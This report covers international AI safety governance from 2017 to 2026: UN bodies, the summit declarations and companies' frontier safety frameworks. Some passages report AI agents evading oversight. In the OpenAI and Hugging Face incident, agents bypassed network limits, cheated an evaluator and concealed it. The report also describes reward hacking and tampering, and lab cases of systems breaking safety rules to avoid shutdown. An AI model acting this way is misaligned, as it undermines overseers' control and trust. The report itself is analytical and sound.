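# International coordination on AI safety: the UN's race against time and the prospects for multilateral institutions

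## The UN's "race against time" and the terms of the debate

International coordination on AI safety is the attempt by governments, the United Nations and other international bodies to manage the risks of advanced artificial intelligence together. Its present form dates from 2023. Most of the concern is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies build these models, mostly in the United States and China. Governments have held summits, endorsed declarations and set up expert bodies, but almost everything they have agreed about these systems is voluntary.

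On 3 March 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the first meeting of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) that it was, "like AI itself", in a race against time (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). The UN General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 experts to assess evidence about AI, and they do not make rules. Guterres told anyone who thought the world was moving too fast that it would never again move as slowly as it was moving then. UN News used "race against time" in a heading in *The world is looking to you for clarity* (2026), and a Philippine newspaper printed an extract of the speech under the title *AI panel races against time* (2026).

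Guterres was referring partly to a deadline. The Panel had a few months to settle its working methods and deliver an assessment before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN's new annual meeting on the subject. The Panel published its assessment on 1 July, five days before the meeting opened. But Guterres also made a much broader claim when he told the experts that they were there to help shape AI while there was still time.

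### Three claims about speed

The larger statement contains three claims: that AI advances faster than the science of its risks, that science moves faster than governments, and that some choices about AI cannot be reversed. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

The case for a "race against time" is strongest for the gap between AI and the science of its risks. In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete had doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks become roughly three to eight times longer between one annual Panel report and the next. Tests of AI risk are also becoming less informative. Models score almost perfectly on a growing number of standard tests, which makes those tests useless for comparing highly capable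 models, and a model that recognises a test may not show its full abilities. Government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share.

In the Geneva speech that the UN published as *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, Guterres said that the internet took 15 years to reach a billion people and AI took two. He likes this figure, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because it measures how fast people adopted the technology. A product can spread quickly and still be well understood, so the figure indicates how many people a mistake could affect but not how likely the mistake is.

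The Panel's own history illustrates the claim about governments. World leaders gave the UN a mandate to create it in 2024, in the Global Digital Compact, a set of shared principles for digital technology. The General Assembly passed the founding resolution on 26 August 2025, and the members first met the following March. They then wrote their preliminary report in four months, though such a report mostly gathers existing research. When the Panel released the report, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs it, said that AI was outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt. The Panel found that even in advanced economies, most governments lack the technical staff to follow the changes.

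The Panel called the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers need evidence before they make large decisions, but by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to act. Guterres's answer at the launch was "Do not wait" (UN, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). That is reasonable advice, but rules that governments write early can fit the wrong technology. The Panel itself warned that institutions built to oversee static models do not fit AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on their own towards a goal.

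How much it matters if governments act late depends on whether mistakes can be reversed. If governments could correct any error with AI afterwards, acting late would be harmful but tolerable, and they could learn from the damage as they usually do. Guterres told the Geneva meeting that some lines, once crossed, "cannot be uncrossed". The clearest example is the release of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. Once anyone can download them, the developer can no longer monitor how people use the model or cut off their access. Guterres's other example, the concentration of computing power and talent in a few companies and countries, can become hard to reverse but not impossible.

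The most serious possible danger is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Nobody has a good measure of how likely a severe case is. In its September 2026 brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI declined to estimate either the probability or the timing. The argument for haste therefore depends most on the claim scientists can say least about, and a government that doubts that claim can accept everything else Guterres says and still prefer to wait.

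For countries that have little AI, delay also means waiting longer for its benefits. Guterres reminded the Geneva meeting that penicillin took decades to reach the villages that needed it most, and said that AI did not have to take as long. The UN is therefore asking for both faster safeguards and faster spread of the technology.

### How the framing changed between 2017 and 2026

Guterres devoted two sentences to AI in his first speech at the opening of the General Assembly. Guterres (2017), in *Secretary-General's Address to the General Assembly*, listed seven "threats and tests" and mentioned AI under the sixth, the dark side of innovation, between the dark web and genetic engineering. He said, in French, that AI could spur development and improve living conditions but could also have a dramatic effect on labour markets and on "la société mondiale", global society. (The English version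 he quoted in Geneva nine years later has "global security" instead.) He added that governments and international organisations were not prepared. He was thus already complaining about slow institutions in 2017, but only later began to warn that time was running out.

The word "race" first entered the debate in connection with weapons, when Guterres warned the Assembly in September 2018 that machines able to select and attack targets on their own could trigger new arms races (Xinhua, 2018). In September 2023, ten months after the launch of ChatGPT, he called AI a subject of "both awe and fear" and asked leaders to consider a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate (The Washington Times, 2023). Two years later he told the Security Council that "the window is closing to shape AI" (Global Issues, *AI must not decide humanity's fate, UN chief warns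 Security Council*, 2025). The phrase "race against time" followed in March 2026.

On 16 September 2026, Guterres changed the metaphor, telling reporters that the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety", as Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'* reported. The change matters for policy. In a race against time, governments share a goal, and any of them helps by moving sooner. Competitors in a race to the bottom cut back on safeguards because they fear losing ground to one another. One that slows down alone may only fall behind, so it needs assurance that the others are slowing down too. Guterres drew that conclusion at the same press conference, saying that isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied voluntary pauses would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails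 for AI* (2026).

US President Donald Trump uses the word in yet another sense, to mean a contest to be won. At the General Assembly debate a week later, ITWeb reported, Trump said "Whoever wins superintelligence wins", and promised to encourage the technology while monitoring its risks. A government that sees AI this way will regard shared limits on its development as a concession to rivals, and that view is a more immediate obstacle to an agreement than the slow pace of diplomacy.

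Governments are at least paying more attention to AI. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that 135 countries mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches in September 2026, up from close to 50 in 2025 and three in 2017. The share of the UN's 193 members mentioning it therefore rose from about a quarter to 70 percent in one year. The earlier figures suggest that Guterres was exaggerating when he said in 2023 that AI was "on everyone's lips". Speakers can also mention AI without supporting common rules, as Trump did several times in his speech.

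### Why the risks cross borders

Developers train the leading AI models in very few places, but software costs almost nothing to distribute, and the harm can occur anywhere. Two examples illustrate this, one of misuse, where people use a working system to cause harm, and one where control of a system fails.

The misuse case is sexual deepfakes. The Scientific Panel cited an estimate that people had manipulated images of 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South into such deepfakes, for instance with apps. A government in one of those countries can prosecute offenders on its own territory, but it has far less power over a foreign company that built the app or the underlying model. If anyone can download the model, users can strip out its safeguards without the developer knowing. Many governments also lack the people to respond to digital attacks. Head Topics, in *UN Secretary-General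 to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, reported that, according to figures Gill cited from the World Development Report 2026, high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six.

The other case happened between May and July 2026 at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. AI agents in the company's cybersecurity training and evaluations bypassed network restrictions, communicated across runs that were meant to stay separate, cheated an evaluator, and tried to hide the cheating. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers worldwide. The Scientific Panel found that no human directed the individual steps.

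The failure of control was partial and temporary, because people did stop the agents. It spread between two companies headquartered in the United States and did not visibly cross a national border. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI argued that a local failure of this kind could spread across national boundaries, which is a modest inference given who uses such platforms. The Panel also argued for cooperation even where failures do not spread, because no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern, and each learns faster if the others report theirs.

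Gill still called national action indispensable. He noted that risks also arise far from the frontier, wherever someone deploys AI without adequate safeguards or an understanding of local conditions. A hospital that buys a badly tested system, for example, needs a domestic regulator more than a treaty. The case for international rules is narrower. It covers harms that originate beyond the reach of the government that has to deal with them, and precautions that no competitor will take alone.

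### How a commitment comes to bind a state

International texts on AI differ greatly in legal force. A binding commitment obliges a state under international law, normally through a treaty it has ratified. A voluntary commitment is a declaration, pledge or code that creates political expectations but no legal duty.

A General Assembly resolution is fairly easy to obtain because each member has one vote and none has a veto. The Assembly can use resolutions to create bodies, as it did with the Scientific Panel, but outside the UN's budget and internal affairs its resolutions are only recommendations. The Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto them.

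A political declaration is a text that leaders or ministers endorse, often at a summit. Breaking it is not unlawful, though it may be embarrassing. Guterres and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, issued one in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, calling for a common framework on AI risk. The Berliner Zeitung, in *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*, described it as a political appeal without firm funding pledges rather than an agreement.

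A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, whether its title is convention, protocol or something else. It comes to bind in stages:

- Negotiators adopt a text. Many work under a consensus rule, which lets any one participating state block a decision. The rule reassures powerful states that no majority can outvote them, and it gives each of them the means to stop the work.
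- States sign. For most large treaties signature shows an intention to join, and until a state makes up its mind it must not defeat the treaty's purpose. It does not yet have to carry out the treaty.
- States ratify, which is the formal step by which a signatory agrees to be bound. Domestic politics enters here: a US president can ratify a treaty only after two thirds of the senators present have approved it.
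- The treaty enters into force, usually once a set number of states have ratified. From that date it binds those states and no others.

Years can pass between these stages. The General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 and the United States signed it that month, but the Senate rejected ratification in 1999. The treaty has still not entered into force because all 44 states it names must ratify it first. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the rules for making treaties, was adopted in 1969 and entered into force in 1980.

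An AI treaty would need a further stage, because treaties bind states, and private companies produced 91 percent of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the Scientific Panel. A government that ratified the treaty would still have to pass and enforce a domestic law before the treaty changed anything inside a laboratory.

Whether a commitment is legally binding is also separate from whether anyone can verify it. Verification means collecting evidence so that one party can see whether another is keeping an agreement. States can accept a legal duty without inspections, and a company can give testers access under a voluntary pledge. In a race to the bottom, a voluntary pledge with testing may reassure competitors more than a legal duty without inspections.

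Four questions help compare a nuclear treaty with a summit pledge on AI: what its sponsors proposed, what became binding and whether the states that possess the technology accepted it, how compliance was checked, and how long it took to get from the first formal proposal to an agreed text and then to entry into force. In the Bridgetown call, Guterres wants governments to develop a framework within a year, with independent testing of advanced models and cross-border reporting of serious incidents. None of this is binding yet, and neither the United States nor China has publicly committed to it.

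## The UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue

In October 2023, Guterres appointed 39 experts to a High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a month after asking leaders to consider an AI agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue both originated in that report, which did not recommend an agency.

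### From an advisory body to a resolution

The Advisory Body made seven recommendations, including the Panel and the Dialogue. The other five were an exchange for technical standards, a network to build AI skills and institutions in countries that lack them, a global fund to help pay for that work, a framework for governing the data that AI systems learn from, and a small AI office inside the UN Secretariat. None of the seven would have let the UN inspect a company or stop it from releasing a model.

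The experts discussed an agency with such powers but chose not to propose one at that stage. They put shared evidence and regular discussion first because governments did not yet have a common understanding of the risks. They added that states might need an institution able to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks grew more serious and more concentrated. This order is sensible provided that governments notice when the risks have reached that point, but the experts gave them no way to measure it.

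World leaders took up the first two proposals within days, committing to a scientific panel and a dialogue in the Global Digital Compact of 22 September 2024. They also asked Guterres for ways to finance capacity-building, the UN's term for helping countries acquire skills, infrastructure and institutions. A year later, in *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue*, Guterres called the Compact the first universal agreement on AI governance. The Compact is a political text attached to a General Assembly resolution, so it created no legal duties.

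Diplomats needed another eleven months to settle how the two bodies would work. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, and the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025. According to the UN account of the meeting, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China (the main bloc of developing countries), said the Group had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up its core demands for capacity-building and a real part in the process. Denmark, for the European Union, stressed the Panel's scientific independence. The United States let the resolution pass without a vote, though the same morning it forced one on an unrelated text, which it alone opposed, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states.

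### Choosing the members

The General Assembly appoints the Panel from names that the Secretary-General recommends after an open call. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff cannot serve. Guterres had more than 2,600 candidates, according to the UN release in EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), and proposed 40 people from 37 countries. The United States, China and Germany have two members each. The United States and China, which have about 90 percent of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters, therefore hold a tenth of the seats between them.

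On 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list of Panel members. The UN reported that the Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Another 72 members did not vote. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because of the Russian member, whom it accused of close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

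The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She told the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, rather than try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition in this century.

The objection is weak as a legal argument. Article 13 of the UN Charter requires the General Assembly to initiate studies that promote international cooperation in economic, social and other fields, and the Panel's reviews of existing research are such studies. The Panel also cannot regulate anything. The objection makes more sense politically. If scientists from every region agree on what the risks are, governments can later base rules on their findings, and a country that expects to lead in AI has the most to lose from such rules.

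Spain, speaking also for Costa Rica, replied that AI creates an interdependence that no state can govern by itself. This answers the sovereignty objection fairly directly, because a government does not gain control over foreign AI by refusing to take part. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, argued on grounds of fairness that developing countries wanted a part in shaping the rules, and it regretted that anyone had called a vote. Australia, Israel and South Korea, all close American allies, disagreed with Washington and joined other states in backing an EU statement that welcomed the Panel. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on the Panel despite Washington's opposition.

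### What the Panel may say

The Panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Its members review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, excluding military uses. They write one summary report a year for the Dialogue, and shorter thematic briefs on urgent subjects. UN officials run the secretariat but do not review or approve the findings, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI pointed out in September. The Panel was modelled on the climate panel, but governments have more control over that body and approve its summaries line by line.

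At the launch of the first report, a reporter from Al Jazeera asked why the Panel, which is barred from making recommendations, had not said whether an international body should analyse new models before companies release them. Bengio answered, according to the UN transcript, that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. His co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, said that this restraint made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. She added that prescriptions would come the following week in Geneva, where states are represented.

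The February vote supports Bengio's view. The United States objected even to a panel that cannot make recommendations, and would hardly have objected less to one that could. In practice, though, the panel comes close to making them. Its members wrote in their first report that the proposed Global Fund for AI "may help" poorer countries, and they cited the independent testing of medicines and aircraft as a comparison, so readers can guess what they would recommend. Ressa's answer works only if governments do prescribe something at the Dialogue, whose mandate is to discuss.

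### The preliminary report

Ressa said the members wrote their first report in about a month and a half, using figures that ran only to May 2026. The report represents a broad consensus, though no member had to endorse every point. Ressa called it the floor of their concern, because the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation. If she is right, the report's claims are cautious, which gives its statements about control more weight.

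The Scientific Panel found that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. In laboratory settings, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The lack of a guarantee does not show how often things go wrong, and engineers cannot guarantee the behaviour of most complicated software either. The recorded violations are stronger evidence, although researchers often design laboratory tests to provoke the behaviour they are looking for.

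Governments could tolerate this uncertainty more easily if someone independent measured the risk, but companies mostly measure it themselves, using safety tests they largely design. The leading companies have begun to restrict models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but each company defines its own thresholds and nobody outside verifies them. The Panel wrote that without standardised independent assessment, assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill".

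Outsiders cannot solve this problem with better methods alone. One promising method trains a second program to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model is being honest. Independent evaluators can use it on a closed model only if the company gives them access to that activity.

The Panel found dozens of instruments meant to build ethics and human rights into AI systems. Dickinson's *AI explained*, a UN guide to the report, puts the number of frameworks and guidelines at more than 40. They are fragmented, and hardly anyone measures whether they work, so a government looking for a proven rule to copy in the summer of 2026 would have had trouble finding one.

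All of this adds to the "evidence dilemma", in which proof of harm may arrive too late to be useful. Evidence from one country may also not apply in another. The Panel cited American data showing a relative fall in employment of roughly 15 percent among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data showing almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. A labour minister in another country could use either result to predict what will happen there.

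The Panel nonetheless called the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". Researchers can test AI systems on tasks in realistic environments as well as on quiz questions. Developers can track how a system behaves after release, and governments can require them to report serious incidents, as the EU will do for high-risk systems. These methods cost more than quizzes, and few organisations have invested enough in them. Many governments would also struggle to use the results. The Panel cited a count by the UN's trade and development agency, which found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, are not engaged in major discussions of AI governance.

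### The September brief and its critics

The Panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026 and did not have to rely as heavily on laboratory results as before. The brief covers the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, which was under way while the members were writing their July report. Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that let it do so. Bengio said that all three conditions had now occurred together in a real system.

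The misaligned goal can come from ordinary training. Developers reward an agent for results, and the agent may learn to collect the reward without doing the task as intended (reward hacking) or to interfere with the mechanism that awards it (reward tampering). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that greater capability makes both problems worse, because a more capable agent is better at finding loopholes and concealing what it does.

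The Scientific Panel drew two lessons from the incident. The obvious one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The other is that current training methods can give agents goals nobody intended, and that such agents may knowingly break safety rules and cover up what they have done. Security engineers know how to deal with the first problem. If the second is as serious as the Panel fears, better safeguards may only help for a while, because future agents could understand them and plan around them. The incident is much stronger evidence for the first lesson than for this forecast. Instead of making recommendations, the Panel reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and layered safeguards.

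Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) criticized the brief two weeks later in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. Dignum, a computer scientist, had served on the Advisory Body whose report led to the Panel. The three argue that the system did what its builders had set it up to do. The builders gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and left the rules weak, so harmful shortcuts were the logical route. In their view, the incident is a failure of corporate oversight, and talk of what the agents "wanted" shifts the blame from the company to the model.

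Some of the critics' examples are good. The Panel says that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are only shorthand for observable behaviour, but it also writes that agents "willingly" risked getting no reward to benefit the group. That is a claim about motive, which the agents' text cannot establish. The critics are less fair when they portray the brief as overlooking corporate failure, because the Panel itself named neglected security as the immediate lesson.

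The disagreement matters mostly for the choice of remedy. Tucker and his co-authors want governments to rely on companies' existing liability, which lets governments act without any theory about catastrophic risk. The Panel accepts liability as an established tool but lists its difficulties: proving what caused the harm, deciding what counts as reasonable care, and covering losses too large for one firm. Most UN members face a further difficulty, since their courts may have little power over a company in California. Liability works best for an incident like this one, where both companies are headquartered in the same country.

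The critics also call the Panel itself opaque. Britain had anticipated this complaint in February, when it urged the new members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and managing differences of opinion.

### The Geneva Dialogue

Governments met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside the UN telecommunications agency's AI for Good summit. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the co-chairs counted more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. By either count, the meeting's clearest achievement was to include many countries that had no part in earlier discussions of AI governance.

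The Global Dialogue had a modest mandate. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes its purpose as "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned", with a view to development and closing digital divides. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, who chaired the meeting with Egriselda López of El Salvador, told the opening session that the aim was to understand differences better, not to eliminate them, according to the transcript in the UN's *Setting the Scene*. He also hoped for "a sort of San Francisco moment for AI". States signed the UN Charter, a binding treaty, in San Francisco in 1945, but the participants in Geneva had not come to negotiate a treaty.

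The consultations beforehand had shown that participants' priorities differed widely. From January, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions from governments, companies, researchers and civil society. EIN Presswire reported that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the other groups put safety first. In more than 500 submissions, respondents asked for the process to continue after July.

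People who chose to write in are not a representative sample, but the result fits what governments say elsewhere. In February, China urged the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and Iran made a similar plea. Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate. Their more immediate problem is that they lack the computing power, data and trained people to use AI well or to judge what they buy. A safety agreement that does nothing to help with this will struggle to win their support, however well its sponsors understand the risks.

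The co-chairs' summary leans the same way and lists four areas of emerging convergence. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes the first two. The first is that AI holds promise for development if countries build capacity as well as gain access. The second is that persistent gaps in computing power, data and skills shape which countries can benefit. Human rights and the protection of children were also recurring themes.

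A co-chairs' summary is an account of the discussion written by the two ambassadors who led it, and it does not bind any government. The Geneva meeting therefore left unresolved nearly everything Guterres had asked for in his opening speech. He wanted common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. He also wanted humans to make every high-stakes decision in justice, healthcare and policing, and companies to pledge not to deploy AI systems accessible to children without child-specific safety tests and independent oversight. After the meeting there was still no agreed baseline and no body to check compliance with one. In September the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) noted that governments and companies disagree about the risks, the safeguards required and who should set them.

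The Dialogue has not yet prescribed anything, though Ressa left that task to it. This was only its first meeting, and a two-day event with thousands of participants could not have written technical standards. But the Panel leaves decisions to the Dialogue, and the Dialogue ends in a summary. Neither is responsible for turning findings into rules, so governments would have to assign that task.

### The proposed Global Fund and the next meeting

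The Global Fund for AI is the UN's main response to governments that prioritise building AI capacity. The Advisory Body proposed it in 2024. By September 2025 Guterres had submitted a report on ways to finance capacity-building, including philanthropic money, loans on easy terms, credits for computing time and shared regional centres. At the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026 he named a target of $3 billion. In Geneva he said he would soon send the General Assembly his recommendations for a fund to build skills, data and affordable computing power everywhere.

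He told the same audience that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in the previous year. The Fund's target is about 0.6 percent of that, so the money exists, but donors still have to commit it. Guterres asked governments in Geneva to "back the Fund" and named no donor. The appeal that he and Mottley issued in Bridgetown in November also came without firm funding pledges. A companion scheme has made more progress because it requires less of states. More than 20 have nominated centres for this UN-supported network, which will share knowledge and training.

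The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, ten months after the one in Geneva, according to Mila, the Montreal AI institute that Bengio founded. The Panel's next annual report, its first comprehensive one, will inform the discussion. Guterres will no longer be Secretary-General by then, as his term ends on 31 December 2026.

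## The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

A smaller group of governments began meeting separately before the UN had a panel or a dialogue. Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. The series has no permanent secretariat or fixed membership. Each host chooses the themes, invites the guests and seeks support for a declaration. Every declaration so far has been voluntary.

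| Summit | Endorsed by | United States | China | Severe risks in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Help with chemical and biological weapons; evasion of human oversight |
| Paris, February 2025 | 57 countries and various organisations | No | Yes | None |
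| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Yes | Yes | None |

### What governments endorsed

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, intentional or not. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration contains few requests. Governments gave frontier developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about how they would measure and limit dangerous capabilities. They also resolved to build a shared view of the evidence and to develop national policies, which could differ by country.

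A developer could ignore all of this without breaking any promise, but the declaration was useful as a statement of agreement. The Cambridge researcher Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), called it an important step that showed international consensus on the risks of frontier AI. The United States and China were both part of that consensus and have not since endorsed the same summit text on severe risks.

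Governments were most specific in Seoul. Of the three documents in the Australian government's copy of *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the ministers' statement is the most important for safety. The ministers described severe risks from models that might give non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit.

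With a shared threshold, companies would have known in advance when they had to act, and outsiders would have had a standard to check them against. But China, one of the two countries with most of the frontier developers, attended the ministers' meeting without joining the agreements (MLex, 2024), so it was missing from the strongest text.

The proposals do not appear in the Paris declaration. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has one short paragraph on safety. In it, the signatories praised the first two summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity". Most of the statement is about access, open models, jobs, energy and market concentration. Its most concrete result was a platform, founded by nine countries, to support public-interest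 AI projects.

Business Standard counted 58 countries among the signatories, but the published list names Estonia twice. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for different reasons. US Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address national security well enough.

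Both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, and Russia joined for the first time. The text that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never uses "risk" or "safety". The closest it comes to a safety commitment is a passage in which governments recognised the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". They also took note of a shared collection of testing tools and benchmarks, which is open to anyone and optional to use. The declaration sets no deadlines and does not require any government or company to change anything.

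The declaration was therefore easy to endorse. By 21 February, 88 countries and organisations had done so, and IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported three more within days. The ministry's list has since grown to 92.

### Dilution or inclusion

The summits' focus shifted towards investment as the language on risk disappeared. French President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment around the Paris meeting. In New Delhi, India's technology minister said the country had secured more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments (NewsX, 2026). Fortune (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

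People who came to the summits for safety can reasonably call this dilution. In Seoul, ministers agreed to work on risk thresholds, but two summits later the governments' declaration did not mention risk. Models became much more capable over that period, so the evidence does not explain the change.

There is also a good case that the first summits were too narrow. Only three African countries were represented at Bletchley, while seven signed in Paris and 12 in New Delhi. Guterres warned in Paris against a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots", and Fortune reported that many people hoped the Indian summit would help middle powers influence a technology that a few American and Chinese companies dominate. (Wider participation did not keep everyone, though. Nigeria was at Bletchley and is not on the New Delhi list.)

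The case for inclusion explains why the hosts added access, skills and investment, but not why they stopped covering severe risks. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had all endorsed the Seoul ministers' language on biological weapons and loss of control, so poorer countries were evidently willing to sign a text that covered such risks, and the summits could have become more inclusive without becoming weaker on safety. The change more likely happened because France and India, as hosts, wanted to attract investment, and because the US government had little patience for warnings about AI after January 2025.

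### The companies' promises in Seoul

Companies made the most demanding promises of the summit series. Sixteen had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments when the British and South Korean governments announced them on the first day in Seoul, and more joined later. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists nine American firms among the original 16, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other seven were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China.

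The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) commit each company to assessing a model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training. The company also defines thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and explains how it will stay below those thresholds. If its safeguards cannot keep the risk below a threshold, it will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company also had to publish a safety framework covering these steps by the Paris summit.

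Promising to stop is a serious commitment for a company in a competitive market. But each company sets and checks its own thresholds, a weakness the Scientific Panel later pointed out. Governments and other "trusted actors" may contribute, and the company can revise its approach if it publicly explains the change. Bengio welcomed the commitments at the time and said regulation would obviously have to accompany them.

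### How well companies kept them

The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, reported just after the Paris deadline that most of the 16 companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined those twelve documents for SaferAI, another non-profit, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They drew on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power to write 65 criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. They scored each company from 0 to 100 percent on every criterion, giving firm commitments more credit than phrases such as "may consider", and two further researchers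 reviewed the scores.

The median framework scored 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33, and Cohere scored lowest at 8. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, so the low scores only partly reflect how demanding the criteria are. Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept, which is the main purpose of a threshold. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so if one lowers its standards, the others can lower theirs without breaking their own rules.

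xAI's draft framework, for example, contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests, and in August it published a final framework that omitted those thresholds.

Six signatories had published no framework. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu were in the original group, while 01.AI and Minimax had joined later. The three Chinese companies among them, Zhipu, 01.AI and Minimax, had not kept even the promise that is easiest to check. Alibaba and DeepSeek, also Chinese, never signed.

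Stelling and colleagues graded only what companies wrote, so a company with good internal practices and a vague document scores badly, while one that ignores a good document scores well. Companies have only just begun to write such frameworks, whereas aviation has had decades to develop its rules. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, but an evaluator without such a tie would be preferable. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, so its score applies to an earlier version.

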